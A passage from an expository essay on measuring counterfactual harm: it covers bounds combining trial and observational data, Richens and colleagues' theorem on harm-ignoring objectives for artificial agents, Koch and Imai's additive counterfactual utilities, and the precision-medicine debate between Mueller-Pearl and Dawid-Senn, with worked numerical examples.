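Doctors may recognise severe cases without recording how, and their treatment choices then provide information that a trial lacks. Suppose that among 100 patients outside the trial, 50 are severe cases and 50 are mild. Doctors give Treatment 2 to all of the severe patients and none of the mild ones. Ten of the treated patients die, and everyone else survives.

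When doctors choose whom to treat, every patient they leave untreated survives. In the trial, treating everyone leads to twenty deaths in a hundred, ten more than when doctors choose. The extra ten must be patients whom doctors would have left untreated. They would have survived without the drug, so it harms them. Treating nobody leads to fifty deaths, which must all be among the fifty patients whom doctors would treat. The drug harms none of those fifty, because they would all have died without it. H is therefore exactly 10%, and the same reasoning gives exactly 0 for Treatment 1.

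Tian and Pearl's formulas cover the general case. If q is the survival rate when people choose for themselves, H is at least the largest of

- 0
- p₀ − p₁
- q − p₁
- p₀ − q

and at most the smallest of

- p₀
- 1 − p₁
- P(treated and dies) + P(untreated and survives)
- p₀ − p₁ + P(treated and survives) + P(untreated and dies)

where the probabilities in the last two lines come from the people who choose for themselves.

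If the doctors recognised severity only 90% of the time, the range for Treatment 2 would be 5–15%, the same as with the recorded test. The ranges match because the treatment that a patient or doctor would choose is a fact about the patient before treatment begins, so it can serve as another recorded characteristic (Dawid and Senn, 2023, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*).

In an example from the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, 49% of both women and men in a trial recover with a drug and 21% recover without it, so the drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 21% of either sex. But when people choose for themselves whether to take the drug, women and men fare differently.

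| Out of 100 people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug and recover | 19 | 49 |
| Take the drug and do not recover | 51 | 21 |
| Decline the drug and recover | 21 | 21 |
| Decline the drug and do not recover | 9 | 9 |
| Harmed if everyone takes it | 0 | 21 |
| Helped if everyone takes it | 28 | 49 |

When every man takes the drug, 49 recover, all of whom would have chosen it, so none of the 30 men who would decline it recover with it. Without it, 21 of those 30 recover. The drug therefore harms those 21 men. By similar reasoning, it harms no women.

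Such exact answers require unusual data. If one more man in a hundred had chosen the drug and recovered, the share of men who chose it and recovered would have exceeded the share who recovered when everyone took it, which is impossible if both datasets describe the same population. With less extreme figures for people who choose their own treatment, Dawid and Senn narrow the range only from 0–21% to 0–12%.

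Narrowing the range can still be enough to make a decision. In a vaccine example that Deja takes from Mueller and colleagues, trial data imply that 20–57% of older patients and 10–55% of younger ones would survive only if vaccinated. Adding observational data could narrow these ranges to 20–40% for older patients and 40–55% for younger ones, in which case younger patients should get a scarce vaccine first.

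All of this assumes that the two datasets come from the same population and that a treatment works equally well whether people choose it or researchers assign it. Dawid and Senn think the first assumption is very unlikely to hold. They cite the TARGET trial of painkillers for osteoarthritis, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways at the start, and even the outcomes of those who took lumiracoxib differed. Patients in a trial could differ much more from those in a set of hospital records.

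Deja's method avoids this problem by recruiting everyone together, then randomly assigning some people to a treatment and letting others choose their own. It still assumes that being free to choose doesn't itself change the outcome.

### Objectives that depend only on actions and outcomes

An artificial agent that learns from such data faces the same difficulty. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the outcome and facts that the action can't affect. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem about ordinary rewards is that for any factual objective, there is a change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the objective ranks a strictly harmful action first or joint first.

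The theorem requires a default action and at least two others. For any two of these actions, the best outcome of each must be better for the user than the worst outcome of the other. This condition fails for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

Swapping the mechanisms of Treatments 1 and 2 illustrates the idea behind the proof. The survival rates stay the same, so every factual objective ranks the drugs the same way before and after the swap. An objective that ranks Treatment 1 first favors the harmful drug after the swap, and one that ranks Treatment 2 first favors it before the swap. An objective that ranks them equally permits the harmful choice in both cases.

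The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Designers can guard against changes they foresee, for example by recording fatal reactions and penalising them whichever drug causes them. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for every factual objective, but it needs an exception for objectives that always favour the default action. Harm is measured against the default action, so taking that action causes no harm and can't be strictly harmful.

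For an agent that maximises the user's expected utility, the failure always involves a tie between actions, because the less harmful action must have at least as much expected utility as the chosen one, which already has the most. Such an agent could avoid strictly harmful actions by breaking ties in favour of the action with the least expected harm. Other factual objectives, such as one with an extra penalty for deaths after Treatment 2, can fail without a tie.

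Penalizing harm also does not solve the problem of missing data. An agent that knows only the survival rates could assume the worst case, a harm of 20% for each drug. Each drug would then score 0.8 − 0.2λ, where λ is the extra weight on harm, while no treatment scores 0.5. With λ above 1.5, the agent would give neither drug, even though Treatment 1 harms nobody.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the worst can be too conservative, and that bounds may not yield a recommendation. In their example, a judge chooses between release and cash bail. If the outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. Without assuming independence, the share for whom bail causes rearrest could be anything from 0 to 14%. If a harm counts twice as much as a benefit, release is better whenever that share exceeds 2.4%, so the two rearrest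 rates alone don't determine which decision is better.

### Utilities whose averages can be estimated

Instead of bounding harm, a decision maker could use only utilities whose averages can be estimated. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) determines which counterfactual utilities have this property. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the option each person gets is unrelated to how they would respond, and that every option has some chance of being used.

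A counterfactual utility is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and on the outcome of only one option:

u(d; y₀, y₁, …) = u₀(d, y₀) + u₁(d, y₁) + …

The average of the sum is the sum of the averages, and a trial can estimate each average separately. Koch and Imai prove that no other utility has an average that data can determine in every population. If we only want to compare decisions, we can also add a term that depends on all the outcomes together but not on the decision, because that term cancels out.

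When there are two options and each patient lives or dies, a short argument shows what additivity rules out. Suppose that, among the hundred patients of Treatment 1, ten who would survive either way and ten who would die either way are replaced with ten whom the drug saves and ten whom it harms. The survival rates stay the same, and the mix of patients is now exactly that of Treatment 2. If survival rates are to determine whether treating is better, this replacement must make no difference. The value of treating someone the drug saves plus the value of treating someone it harms must therefore equal the value of treating someone who would survive either way plus the value of treating someone who would die either way.

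Suppose that treating an unaffected patient is worth 0 and saving a life is worth 1. Additivity then requires causing a death to be worth exactly −1. It therefore rules out giving harm extra weight, which Richens and colleagues designed their penalty to do. Koch and Imai make the same point about utilities that count killing a patient as worse than failing to save one.

With only two options, an additive utility always ranks decisions in the same way as some ordinary utility, but with three it can produce rankings that no ordinary utility can. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release a defendant, order supervision or detain them until trial. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. That regret depends on only one outcome besides the actual one, so it fits an additive utility. If detention and release were the only options, rewarding successful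 releases would have the same effect as penalising needless detention. With supervision as a third option, the reward would also favour release over supervision, which the judge may not want.

The judge may also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. This penalty depends jointly on the outcome under release and the outcome under supervision, so an additive utility can't include it.

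As an exception, every counterfactual utility is additive when outcomes are yes-or-no and the options satisfy a monotonicity condition. But if the condition is that treatment never hurts, there is no harm to penalise.

Koch and colleagues prove that adding the weaker version of their further axiom to the other four gives exactly the additive utilities.

### The dispute in precision medicine

Researchers in precision medicine, which aims to fit treatment to the individual patient, disagree about whether counterfactual harm should affect the choice of treatment. Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately, not just the difference between them. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" and say a doctor should use the patient's known characteristics to choose the treatment with the higher probability of recovery.

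Dawid and Senn mainly argue that any other rule leads to fewer recoveries. In the example of the two sexes, a doctor might treat men only if the probability of benefit was more than three times the probability of harm. These probabilities are 49% and 21%, so the doctor would withhold the drug, and 21% of men would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud likewise warn that when the outcome is death, giving weight to counterfactual harm generally lets more people die.

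This is a strong objection to a weight of three, but it doesn't show that every extra weight is wrong. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would reject its assumption that only the number of recoveries matters. Treatments 1 and 2 have equal survival rates, so giving a little extra weight to harm when choosing between them causes no additional deaths.

Dawid and Senn also object that the approach relies on facts about what would have happened to each patient, which they think exist only if the universe is deterministic. Even then, they argue, a doctor has to act on the information available. For the men, they would rather find out which treatment each patient would choose. Men who want the drug never recover without it, and men who don't want it never recover with it. If doctors gave the drug only to men who wanted it, 70% would recover.

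That remedy also makes estimates of harm useful even if harm is given no extra weight. If doctors could identify everyone whom a drug would harm and leave them untreated, the survival rate would rise from p₁ to p₁ + H. In the example, the recovery rate could rise by up to 21 percentage points for the men, but not at all for the women. An estimate of H can therefore show where it is worth looking for a better test, though a good enough test may not exist if the outcomes depend on chance events after treatment.

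Mueller and Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud that a rational decision maker should not ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, respond with a general result that judgments of harm based on experiments alone always agree with those based on counterfactuals. They conclude that both sides will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

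Kallus's lower bound makes this result less surprising. Trial data can prove that a treatment harms someone only if some observable group does worse with it on average, and both sides would want to know about such a group. In the example, 70% of the men who would decline the drug recover without it, and none recover with it. The two sides can still disagree when harm is possible but unproven, or when a treatment is better on average for a group but harms some of its members.

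In the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues connect this debate to their earlier dispute with Richens and colleagues. They read Mueller and Pearl as suggesting that doctors treat a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case in which λ is 0. On this reading, Mueller and Pearl use no treatment as the default and count a death as harm only if the patient would have lived without treatment, so Beckers and colleagues make the same objections to them as to Richens and colleagues. They also think that the approach of Dawid, Senn, Sarvet and Stensrud has the same limitations as maximising expected utility. They criticise both sides for considering only harm to individuals, when health policy usually affects groups.
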